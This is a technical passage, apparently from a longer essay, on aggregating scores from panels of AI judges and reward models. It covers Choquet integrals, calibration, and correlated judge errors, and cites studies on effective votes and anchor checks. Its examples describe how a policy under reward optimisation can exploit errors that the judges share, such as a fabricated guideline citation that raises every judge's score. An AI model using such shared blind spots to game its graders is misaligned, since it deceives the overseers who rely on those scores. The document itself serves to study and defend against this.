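The mean favours the first response by 0.67 with either version of judge 1. The minimum and the Choquet integral both reverse their ranking, although nothing in the training data distinguishes the two versions. In the integral, judge 1 has a weight of 0.5 when its score is the lowest and 0.1 when it is the highest, so the same 5 points add 2.5 to one response and 0.5 to the other. A constant shared by all the judges would add the same amount to both responses, so only differences between the judges' constants can change the ranking.

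These differences may be large. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an audit of 5,000 prompts in which a judge was much worse at choosing the best of four responses than its overall correlation with the labels suggested. Most of that correlation came from differences between prompts.

Prompted graders have a stated scale, so they lack this freedom, but the choice of scale is somewhat arbitrary. Liu and colleagues found that the best range of scores to ask for varied across judges and datasets. Averaging over a grader's probabilities for each possible score usually worked better than taking the single score it wrote.

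### Putting the judges on one scale

The usual remedy is to standardize each judge's scores by subtracting their average on held-out data and dividing by their standard deviation. Afrin and Shihab use data kept apart from training, search and the final evaluation. Standardizing gives the judges the same average and spread, but it doesn't remove prompt constants. If a reward model's constant is +5 on half the prompts and −5 on the other half, the constants average to zero, so subtracting the average score leaves them in place.

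Rescaling within each prompt does remove them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) remaps each criterion's scores within the group of responses, because many criteria produce scores in such a narrow range that they barely affect the ranking. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a method that flattens scores beyond the group's typical low and high values, which would also limit the damage from a stray 43. However, rescaling within a group discards information about how good the group is overall. If a safety evaluator scores eight dangerous answers between 1.0 and 1.2, stretching that range to 0–10 gives the least dangerous answer a perfect score.

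A developer could instead score each response relative to a reference response to the same prompt. The constant appears in both scores and cancels:

$$\big[r_j(x,y)+c_j(x)\big]-\big[r_j(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})+c_j(x)\big]=r_j(x,y)-r_j(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Subtracting the reference's scores treats the reference as equally good according to every judge, which can erase a real objection. Suppose the judges' scales already match and the reference scores (7, 7, 3) because the safety evaluator has found a real fault in it. Another response with the same fault and the same scores becomes (0, 0, 0), which looks like unanimous approval. A response scoring (5, 5, 5) becomes (−2, −2, 2). The example capacity ranks the faulty response below this one on the original scores, at 3.8 against 5, but above it after the subtraction, at 0 against −1.2. Any error in a judge's score for the reference also shifts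 that judge's scores for every other response to the prompt by the same amount. It would be safer to use the subtraction only for reward models, with references that people have rated, and to add the rating back afterwards.

Calibration to a common target also deals with unequal steps. Isotonic calibration replaces a raw score with the average human rating of held-out responses that scored about the same, while ensuring that a higher raw score never gets a lower calibrated score. A calibrated 6 then means the same from any judge, at least on average over prompts. Like standardizing, calibration leaves prompt constants in place if the developer fits one curve per judge, so the subtraction has to come first. Calibration can also reveal a useless judge, because scores unrelated to quality all become the overall average, say 5. The minimum across the panel can then never exceed 5, so (9, 9, 5)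 ties with (6, 6, 5). The developer should remove such a judge.

Human ratings are expensive. *Who can we trust?* (2026) instead uses the judges' own comparisons to learn how sharply each judge discriminates between responses, adding one parameter per judge to the Bradley–Terry model. This method consistently beat averaging on benchmarks of generated text. The learned parameters also correlated strongly with consistency, meaning how rarely a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But a judge can be consistent and wrong, so the method can't replace human ratings when the concern is a systematic flaw in a judge.

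Adding a constant to a judge's scores or changing the units doesn't affect ranks, but Afrin and Shihab warn that converting scores to ranks doesn't justify adding them across judges. Suppose one response scores (8.1, 8.1, 2) and another (8, 8, 8). If 2 is the better rank, their ranks are (2, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2). The mean rank favours the first response, and the example capacity gives both 1.2. On the scores themselves, the capacity gives 3.22 and 8. Ranks treat a gap of a tenth of a point and a gap of six points as equal, but a pessimistic rule should depend on how serious an objection is. Adding another response to the comparison can also change the ranks.

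Grabisch, Kojadinovic and Meyer (2008), in *A review of methods for capacity identification*, say that putting criteria on a common scale can take up a large share of the time spent on a decision problem. They then assume the scale exists, as most work on fitting capacities does.

### How many numbers a capacity needs

A general capacity on five judges has 30 weights to choose. Setting the Möbius mass of larger groups to zero reduces this number. Decision theorists call a capacity k-additive if the largest groups with nonzero mass have k members. A 2-additive capacity on five judges has five masses for single judges and ten for pairs, and because these must sum to one, 14 of the 15 are free.

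| Rule | Free values, 5 judges | Free values, 10 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 4 | 9 |
| Ordered weighted average | 4 | 9 |
| Mass on single judges and pairs | 14 | 54 |
| Mass on groups of up to three | 24 | 174 |
| Any capacity | 30 | 1,022 |

*Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) uses 2-additive capacities, as is common, as a compromise between a weighted sum, which ignores interaction, and a general capacity, which is hard to determine.

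Convexity makes 2-additive capacities simpler still. By Timonin's test, a capacity is convex exactly when, for any two judges and any group A that contains both, the masses of all the subgroups of A that contain both add up to at least zero. A 2-additive capacity gives mass only to single judges and pairs, so it is convex exactly when no pair's mass is negative. The single masses can't be negative because they are the judges' own weights. A convex 2-additive capacity on five judges is therefore a set of 15 non-negative numbers that sum to one, and its integral is a weighted mean of the five scores and the lower score from each of the ten pairs.

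The simplification limits how pessimistic the rule can be. Suppose five judges give scores of (9, 9, 9, 9, 2) and the capacity treats them alike. The rule is most pessimistic when all the mass is on pairs. Four of the ten pairs include the dissenter, so the value is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2, which is closer to the mean of 7.6 than to the minimum of 2. A developer who wants one serious objection to be nearly decisive, whichever judge raises it, needs to put mass on larger groups.

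### Fitting a capacity to labelled responses

Suppose people have rated some responses for target quality. For given scores, the integral is linear in the weights. A response that scores (9, 6, 3) has the value

$$3+3\,v(\{1,2\})+3\,v(\{1\})$$

The scores determine which weights appear and what multiplies them. If response k has score vector x⁽ᵏ⁾ and rating yₖ, the developer can choose the capacity that minimizes

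$$\sum_k\left(C_v\big(x^{(k)}\big)-y_k\right)^2$$

subject to v being 0 for the empty group and 1 for the full panel, no single judge having a negative weight, and

$$v(A\cup\{i,j\})+v(A)\ \ge\ v(A\cup\{i\})+v(A\cup\{j\})$$

for every two judges i and j and every group A without them. The last condition is convexity. It makes each judge's contribution grow with the group, so non-negative single weights are enough to guarantee that adding a judge never lowers a group's weight. Five judges require 80 inequalities for convexity and five for the single weights. A squared error with linear constraints is a quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. Grabisch and colleagues describe a package that handles ten criteria comfortably with a general capacity, and 32 if only groups of two or three have mass.

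Comparisons can replace ratings. If people prefer one response to another, the preferred response should have the larger integral, which is again a linear constraint on the weights. The developer can also put the difference between the two integrals into the Bradley–Terry formula and maximize the probability of the labels, which is still a convex problem.

The harder problem is that many capacities may fit equally well. Grabisch and colleagues give an example with seven students, five subjects and a teacher's ranking that no weighted mean can reproduce. They fit a 2-additive capacity, with 14 free values, to seven desired overall marks and reproduce all seven exactly. A general capacity, found by making small adjustments to the plain mean, also reproduces them exactly. The average importance of statistics, measured by its Shapley value, is 0.29 in the 2-additive capacity and 0.24 in the general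 one. A method that uses only the ranking, and spreads the students' overall marks as far apart as possible, gives statistics an importance of 0.45 and probability theory an importance of zero. Choosing the capacity closest to a given starting point makes the answer unique.

AI developers can collect far more than seven ratings, but these may miss the groups of judges that matter. If five judges give a response five different scores, it provides information about only four of the 30 weights, those of the top judge, the top two, the top three and the top four. If the safety evaluator is almost never alone in disliking a response in the labelled data, the weight of the other four judges together remains a guess. A policy in training may produce many responses that only the safety evaluator dislikes, and the starting point then determines the outcome. Grabisch and colleagues suggest starting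 from the plain mean when there is no clear requirement, but this is the least cautious convex choice among rules that treat all judges alike. A cautious developer could start from the minimum instead, or label responses that an earlier search has pushed towards high scores.

Fitting the scales and the capacity together is more ambitious, and the problem is no longer convex because the unknown scores multiply the unknown weights. Timonin knew of only a few attempts, all using approximate methods on small examples. Even unlimited data may not determine both the scales and the capacity. In a weighted mean, for example, doubling a judge's scale and halving its weight leaves the combined score unchanged. This ambiguity disappears only if the capacity includes enough interaction between judges.

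A fitted capacity is the convex rule that best predicts ratings for the kind of response people have rated, so it also doesn't represent ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense. If the judges' errors on those responses are mostly independent noise, the best fit may be close to a weighted mean, which would apply little pessimism to responses nobody has seen.

### Asking for comparisons

A developer without labels can constrain the capacity v by stating preferences between score vectors. If the developer prefers (6, 6, 6) to (9, 2, 9), then 6 is at least 2 + 7v({1, 3}), so the weight of judges 1 and 3 together is at most 4/7. If the developer prefers (9, 2, 9) to (4, 4, 4), it is at least 2/7.

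Benabbou and colleagues choose the questions by minimax regret. For each option, a linear program finds the most that the person could lose by choosing it instead of another, over all capacities consistent with the answers so far. The person then compares the option with the smallest maximum loss against its strongest rival, and the process repeats until that loss is small enough. After the two answers above, (9, 2, 9) is worth between 4 and 6. The person could lose up to one point by choosing either it or (5, 5, 5) over the other, so the next question should compare the two. The answer will halve the remaining range of the weight.

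On routing problems with 300 cities and seven objectives, the method needed at most 25 questions. It can stop early because it only has to find a good option in a given set, not learn the whole capacity. But a policy keeps producing new responses during training, so a developer would have to ask more questions or return to them later. The meaning of the answers is also somewhat uncertain, because it depends on whether the person answering reads the responses and judges their content or sees only the scores and gives an opinion about the judges.

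### Capacities from stated confidence

It may be easier to ask how far each judge deserves trust. Basili (2018), in *Aggregation of experts' opinions and conditional consensus opinion*, builds a convex capacity from lower and upper bounds on the probability of each state of the world. With judges as states, these become bounds aⱼ and bⱼ on each judge's weight, and

$$v(A)=\max\Big(\sum_{j\in A}a_j,\ \ 1-\sum_{j\notin A}b_j\Big)$$

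A group of judges gets at least the sum of its members' minimum weights, and at least what remains of the total weight of 1 when every judge outside the group has its maximum. The example capacity comes from giving judges 1 and 2 between 0.1 and 0.5 each and judge 3 between 0.2 and 0.8. The minimums for judges 1 and 3 add up to 0.3, but judge 2 can have at most 0.5, which leaves at least 0.5 for the pair, so the pair gets 0.5.

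Five judges need ten bounds instead of 30 weights. If several auditors supply bounds, Basili takes the highest minimum and the lowest maximum for each state, and asks them to reconsider if no probabilities satisfy all the bounds. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, give some support for using a range of weightings. They show that if a cautious decision-maker consults cautious experts, a natural Pareto condition is equivalent to the decision-maker using a set of weightings of the experts, though the condition does not determine which set.

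Contamination is an even shorter method. The developer chooses one best-guess weighting w and a number ε for how far it might be wrong, then gives each group of judges A the weight (1 − ε)w(A), except the full panel, which keeps weight 1. With five judges, this takes five numbers, ε and four of the weights, because the weights sum to 1. The integral is then (1 − ε) times the weighted mean plus ε times the minimum. With equal weights, this is the blend of mean and minimum from the previous section, and with two judges it is the rule that Gajdos and Vergnaud derived from aversion to conflict.

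Engineers who combine classifiers often use a Sugeno λ-measure, as *A Choquet Fuzzy Integral Vertical Bagging Classifier for Mobile Telematics Data Analysis* (2019) does. It needs only one confidence value per classifier. For groups with no member in common,

$$v(A\cup B)=v(A)+v(B)+\lambda\,v(A)\,v(B)$$

and λ takes the value that gives the full panel a weight of 1. If the single values sum to less than one, λ is positive and the capacity is convex. With 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 for the three judges, λ is about 8.86. Judges 1 and 2 together then get 0.29, although the example capacity gave them only 0.2 because they share a base model. The value of (9, 9, 2) rises from 3.4 to 4.0. A single λ rewards every agreement according to the same formula, so the developer can't say which judges are related.

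Confidence can also come from the models themselves. *Multi-Agent Framework for Audit Risk Assessment* (2026) has three agents estimate the probability that a company is a high audit risk. It measures each agent's uncertainty by the entropy of its estimate, which is highest at one half, and assigns that share of the mass to "high or low". An estimate of 0.9 puts about 0.48 on high risk, 0.05 on low risk and 0.47 on the pair. These masses define a convex capacity over answers, whereas the capacities in the running example are over judges. The method also treats known odds as ignorance. An agent with evidence that a coin is fair would report one half, as would an agent with no information about the coin. The method would put all the mass on the pair in both cases, which Ellsberg's two urns were meant to distinguish.

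### Redundant judges

Grabisch and colleagues call two criteria redundant if their joint weight is less than the sum of their separate weights. In their example, a teacher wants statistics and probability to be treated as redundant because the subjects overlap. This requires a negative mass on the pair, but the lowest mass a convex capacity can give a pair is zero.

Exact copies cause little difficulty. They always give the same score, so the calculation never uses the weight of either copy alone, and the developer can lower those individual weights as far as convexity requires. The conflict arises with near-copies that sometimes disagree.

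Suppose people give a rating of 4 to responses that score (9, 2, 2), (2, 9, 2) and (9, 9, 2), with equally many of each, so a second approval adds nothing to the rating. An unconstrained fit gives judge 1, judge 2 and the pair the same weight, 2/7. With the convexity constraint, the best fit is 4/21 for each judge and 8/21 for the pair. The fitted rule then gives 3.33 to responses with one approval and 4.67 to those with both. It overrates responses that both near-copies score highly, and a developer should worry about those responses most if the judges share a flaw.

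Redundancy may be the normal case even when judges don't share errors. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) measured how much groups of signals improved language models' estimates of a hidden fact. When the signals were independent given the truth, each one added less to a larger group, apart from small deviations that the paper attributes to noise. The opposite happened with a pair of signals designed to be informative only together. Neither improved the estimates at all alone, but together they improved them by 0.621 nats, about 90 percent of one bit. A developer who sets each group's weight by how much information it provides will therefore usually get a concave capacity, and the Choquet integral will be optimistic.

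The weights in a convex capacity are easier to understand as the minimums that define its core. The minimum for a pair of judges can never be below the sum of their individual minimums, however similar the two are, so the developer has to account for similarity through the pair's maximum. To say that judges 1 and 2 together deserve at most 0.3, the developer gives judge 3 a minimum of 0.7. This limits the weight of near-copies and keeps the capacity convex, but it requires more trust in the other judges.

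Merging the near-copies first is often better. The developer averages judges 1 and 2 into one source and applies a two-source capacity to that average and judge 3. If each source has a weight of 0.2, this gives the maxmin rule from section three that weights judges 1 and 2 equally, which no capacity on the three judges can express. Another copy of judge 1 would join the same average without giving the source more weight. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) makes a related case for counting sources of evidence separately from reports. In its simulation, treating many reports from one source as separate evidence produced large calibration errors, but the dependence was built in, so the result doesn't show how dependent real models are. Merging works only if the developer knows which judges belong together, which depends on how their errors correlate.

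### Tests with language models

Some training rewards already have the form of a convex Choquet integral, with the criteria of a marking scheme in place of judges. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes the default as a sum or weighted sum of the criterion scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a response can make up for missing a critical criterion under such a sum by meeting easier ones. It examines an alternative that puts criteria in a group and rewards the group only if the response meets all of them.

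Suppose the criteria for an ibuprofen answer are a correct dose, a warning about blood-pressure tablets and clear wording. With equal weights, an answer that lacks only the warning earns 2/3. If the dose and the warning instead form a group that earns 2/3 only when both are met, the same answer earns 1/3. Each criterion scores 0 or 1, so the lowest score in a group is 1 only when all its criteria are met, and the reward for meeting them all is the group's Möbius mass. If no criterion carries a penalty, the masses are non-negative, which makes the capacity convex. This doesn't protect against a faulty judge if the same language model checks every criterion.

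*Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* directly tests Choquet fusion, using the method from section two for judging whether one event caused another. Across three datasets and six language models, the method's precision was on average 9.3 percent higher than that of the next-best training-free method, and its F1 score, which balances precision against missed cases, was 6.2 percent higher. With GPT-4o-mini on one dataset of news articles, it had an F1 score of 33.6 for detecting causal links, against 24.7 for a rival method that used the same sub-questions but accepted a causal link only if all the answers agreed.

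The gain is evidence for combining graded answers, but almost no evidence for convexity. The method weights a group by adding its members' contributions and capping the sum at 1. If the cap takes effect before the whole panel is included, the capacity isn't convex. For example, with three sources worth 0.5 each, every pair already has weight 1, so two overlapping pairs have a total weight of 2, while their union and overlap total only 1.5. The method also adds a bonus based on products of the scores, which takes it outside the Choquet family. Its sources are one model's answers to different questions, so the gain is little evidence about combining several judges' scores of the same thing.

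Researchers in other fields have fitted capacities to data for years. *Multiple Instance Choquet Integral Classifier Fusion and Regression for Remote Sensing Applications* (2018) describes how to learn a capacity for combining classifiers when labels apply to sets of examples instead of single ones. This method would suit a developer who has a thumbs-down for a whole conversation but doesn't know which turn caused it. There appears to be no published test of a fitted convex capacity for reward models, so nobody has shown that one predicts human ratings better than a fitted weighted mean, or that it holds up better when a policy searches for high scores.

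## Errors that the judges share

A convex capacity lowers a response's combined score when some judges give it a low score. When every judge overrates a response for the same reason, there are no low scores to bring the combined score down.

Suppose the developer has already put the judges on a common scale and removed their prompt constants. The score that judge j gives a response is then

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

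where q is the response's target quality, c is the shared error and uⱼ is the judge-specific error. For a single response the split is arbitrary, because adding a point to c and taking one from every uⱼ leaves the scores unchanged. It has a definite meaning over many responses if the judge-specific errors average zero and are independent of one another and of c.

### Why no capacity removes shared error

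Suppose an answer to the ibuprofen question recommends a dose and cites a clinical guideline that doesn't exist. The answer deserves a 3, but all three judges add 5 points for the citation. With judge-specific errors of 1, 0 and −1, the scores are (9, 8, 7). The example capacity gives 7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 7.3, well above the 5 that the honest general answer gets. Without the citation, the scores would have been (4, 3, 2) and the combined score 2.3, so the shared error raises the combined score by the full 5 points. The minimum also rises by 5, from 2 to 7.

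This happens with every capacity:

$$C_v(x_1+c,\dots,x_n+c)=C_v(x_1,\dots,x_n)+c$$

This holds because the integral adds up the increments between one score and the next, each multiplied by the weight of the judges who support it. Adding c to every score keeps the judges in the same order and leaves the gaps between their scores unchanged. Only the first increment, from zero to the lowest score, grows by c. All the judges support that increment, and the full panel has a weight of 1, so the integral also grows by c. *A note on the Choquet type operators* (2020) gives a shorter argument for this property, called translation invariance. A constant vector gives every judge the same score, so it is comonotonic with every vector, and the integral of a sum of comonotonic vectors is the sum of their integrals.

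Applied to the split, the result is

$$C_v(r)=q+c+C_v(u)$$

The choice of capacity affects only the last term. If the capacity is convex and the judge-specific errors average zero, that term is zero or negative on average, because the lowest weighted mean in the core can't exceed any other. This deduction might offset an average overestimate, but it is the same for a response with a large shared error as for one without, provided the judges disagree about them equally. In the earlier example of random noise, a response that deserved 6 averaged 5.65. A response that also deserved 6 but had a shared error of 2 would average 7.65, and its 2-point lead would remain however pessimistic the capacity was.

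The other rules in use have the same property. The variance penalty doesn't change when every score rises by c, and the entropic rule's output rises by c because the constant factors out of the exponentials. A cap on scores would limit very large shared errors, but it would also limit the scores of excellent responses.

Capacities do help when only part of the panel shares an error. If the fake citation fools judges 1 and 2 but not judge 3, and there is no other error, the scores are (8, 8, 3). The 5 points by which judges 1 and 2 exceed judge 3 are multiplied by the pair's weight of 0.2, so the answer gets 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4, compared with a plain mean of 6.33. An overestimate shared by a group counts in proportion to the group's weight, which the developer can choose for every group except the full panel.

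### How many judges a panel is worth

The effective number of judges measures how much averaging achieves when errors are correlated. Suppose each of k judges has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean error combines k variances and k(k − 1) covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

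Independent judges would give σ² divided by their number, so the panel is worth

$$k_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In the model above, ρ is the shared error's fraction of one judge's error variance. However many judges the developer adds, the effective number stays below 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli measured how much nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, share errors. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets of short reasoning questions, where 100 people had labelled each item. A judge was wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label. On the main dataset, MNLI, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to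 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Any number of judges with that mean correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent judges.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. In about half of the mistakes on these items, the judges saw a contradiction where the annotators saw none. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the more than 99.9 percent predicted by Kohli's model of independent voters.

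Kohli also ran the panel on 1,000 items from RewardBench, where a judge must pick the better of two responses. This is close to what a reward model does.

| Dataset | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
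| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The simulated judges in the last column have the same error patterns as the real ones but vote independently. On the three human-labelled datasets, the simulation also allows for some items being harder than others.

Better weights recovered little of the difference. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without labels. It lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0 to 70.7 percent, probably because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, and judges who share errors often agree. It did best on AlphaNLI, closing about a tenth of the gap to the simulated judges. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which requires labels, gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other datasets. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation on MNLI to 0.456.

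Some of these errors are debatable. On 821 of the 1,000 MNLI items, more than a fifth of the annotators disagreed with the most common label, and a judge who sided with the minority was not necessarily wrong. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on the other 179 items.

The figure also seems to hold outside Kohli's panel. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, applied the same formula to 21 judge configurations and found a mean correlation of 0.36, or about 2.6 effective votes. The panel still beat every one of its members, so a panel with few effective votes can still be useful. But a developer shouldn't count 21 matching verdicts as 21 independent pieces of evidence.

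### Which models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, the rate was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

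Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. They also agreed more when both were accurate, even after allowing for these factors. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13.5 percentage points more of their joint errors than two average models did, while sharing a company added 2.2 points. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, less than a shared company (6.6) or a shared architecture (7.6).

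A developer should not conclude that weak judges make a safer panel. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two judges both accept a false claim as

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the judges' error rates on false claims. If both rates are 20 percent and the correlation is 0.36, the judges fail together on 9.8 percent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. More accurate judges can therefore have more correlated errors and still fail together less often.

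Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in data from 15 open-weight models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true claims from false ones using each model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the rate at which both probes accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly with another kind of probe, so model family is a weak guide to choosing judges for a panel.

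Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a predictor of shared errors that needs no labels. They collected many responses from 38 models to the same open-ended prompts and measured how much space a file-compression program saves by compressing two models' responses together rather than separately. They adjusted for the responses' length and the characters in them, so a large saving suggests that the models build their text in similar ways. Pairs with small savings shared fewer wrong answers on each of ten unrelated benchmarks, though the association was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22. Differences in the responses' meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once they held this measure fixed. Groups of five models chosen for diversity by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers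 under majority vote than equally capable groups.

### What disagreement measures

When the judges disagree about a response, a developer can see that at least one of them is wrong. It is tempting to treat agreement as evidence that they are all right. Afrin and Shihab show why this fails. They measure disagreement by the variance across the k judges' scores for a response:

$$D=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(r_j-\bar r)^2=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(u_j-\bar u)^2$$

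Target quality and shared error are both the same for every judge, so they cancel when we subtract the mean. If the judge-specific errors are independent and equally variable, the average disagreement and the variance of the mean score's error are

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{k-1}{k}\mathrm{Var}(u),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}$$

Suppose one panel of three judges has a shared error with a standard deviation of 2 points and judge-specific errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its average disagreement is 0.17, and its mean score has an error variance of 4.08. In a second panel of three, the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the judge-specific errors 2. Its average disagreement is 2.67, sixteen times as high, but the error variance of its mean score is only 1.58. A developer who chose the panel that agreed more would therefore get the less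 accurate mean score.

Pessimistic rules rely on the same information. By translation invariance, a Choquet integral equals the mean score plus the integral of each judge's deviation from the mean:

$$C_v(r)=\bar r+C_v(r_1-\bar r,\dots,r_k-\bar r)$$

With a convex capacity that treats the judges alike, the second term is the deduction for disagreement, and it depends only on judge-specific error. If the distributions of these errors have the same shape in both panels, the deduction would on average be four times as large for the second panel as for the first, even though the first panel's mean is much further from the truth.

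No cleverer formula can get round this. If three judges all give a response 9, the response may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 4 and have a shared error of 5. The scores are identical in both cases, so anything computed from them is too. Afrin and Shihab extend this to whole datasets. Take any function h of the prompt and response that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Add h to target quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

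$$(q+h)+(c-h)+u_j=q+c+u_j$$

Every score stays the same, and the errors still average zero. More responses or more judges would not help a developer tell the two cases apart, even though different responses may deserve to win in each. This result is stronger than translation invariance because it covers every rule that uses only the scores. To learn about shared error, a developer must either assume something about its structure or use evidence from outside the panel.

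### Evidence from outside the panel

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without any labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask two judges about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both judges accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose two judges assess 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, they also both accept the true claim, so a developer who doesn't know the answers can still be sure that the shared error rate is at least 6 percent. In the other 4, at least one judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which looks the same as a correct, consistent verdict. On three datasets, typically between 8 and 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but contradictions could prove shared errors in only 2 to 11 percent.

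The models' activations contain information that is missing from their scores. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on activations to pick out false claims among those that two probes had accepted. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82 percent of the time on data like its training data, but only about 65 percent of the time on new datasets. Ordinary classifiers trained to recognize true claims reached 90 percent on familiar data. The detector therefore seems to have worked as a better judge of the claims, without finding a feature specific to shared errors.

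The most direct evidence is a separate measurement of target quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. It could be an expert's rating, the result of running a program, or a strong judge that the developer keeps off the panel. An anchor usually has errors of its own, and these distort the result. Suppose the anchor reports q + η, where η is its error. Subtracting the anchor from judge j's score leaves

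$$r_j-(q+\eta)=(c-\eta)+u_j$$

The anchor's error η appears in every judge's measured error, just as a shared error would. If η is independent of the judges' errors, the measured variance of the shared error c is Var(c) + Var(η). If both variances are 1, the developer will estimate the variance of the shared error as 2 and think the panel is worse than it is.

A second anchor corrects this. The developer measures the errors once against each anchor and takes the covariance of the two sets of results:

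$$\mathrm{Cov}(c-\eta_1,\;c-\eta_2)=\mathrm{Var}(c)$$

The terms involving η₁ and η₂ vanish if the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, a single noisy anchor inflated the estimated error variance of the panel's mean by roughly the anchor's own variance, while the two-anchor estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625.

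The independence condition is hard to meet. If the two anchors share an error, its variance remains in the estimate. If an anchor makes the same mistake as the judges, the estimate misses part or all of the shared error. In the extreme case where η equals c, the panel seems to have no shared error. Human ratings can fail in this way, because reward models learn from them and may pick up the raters' preference for flattery or confident prose. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge. Two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the choice of anchor could change the conclusions.

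Faulty anchors also affect the measurements in this section. Afrin and Shihab compared four reward models from three families with a single held-out model and found the four equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. If the held-out model's errors were independent of theirs, the true number is higher. In Kohli's data, when a human label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is counted as wrong at once.

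Two anchors also need a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the variance from 80 pairs of responses to mathematics problems. The margin for sampling error was about 0.61, while a typical estimate was only 0.017. They calculate that a useful margin would require around 100,000 pairs. A rough estimate without a guarantee would need fewer.

A developer who knows the variance of the shared error can judge how far to trust the panel overall, but not which responses to reject. That requires outside evidence on each response and a rule that lets the evidence overrule the panel. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven language models judge 3,241 computer programs by majority vote, then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the available tests. The effective number of votes did not measurably change. Accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage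 points on programs where the judges had split four to three, and not at all on the others, because one vote can't reverse a larger majority. The judges had made 370 of their 569 mistakes in votes that were not close.

Replacing a vote from the majority side each time raised overall accuracy from 82.4 to 85.6 percent, but the test result alone was right 87.6 percent of the time. A capacity could use the test result better than a majority vote does, by giving every group that lacks it a weight near zero. A failed test would then be enough to reject a program that all the language models had approved. This veto suits the check because Shu counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests, so rejecting one that fails some of them is never wrong by that standard. A less reliable check should have less influence. When a developer can't check every response, Shu's results suggest checking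 those with close votes, where a single extra vote helps. This would miss factual mistakes that the judges tend to overlook together. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for these mistakes and sends high-risk approvals to a check grounded in evidence.

### When every judge fails at once

The effective number of judges depends only on pairwise correlations, and these don't determine how often all the judges fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives an example with three judges:

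| Number of judges who are wrong | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 3/4 |
| Two | 3/4 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1/4 |

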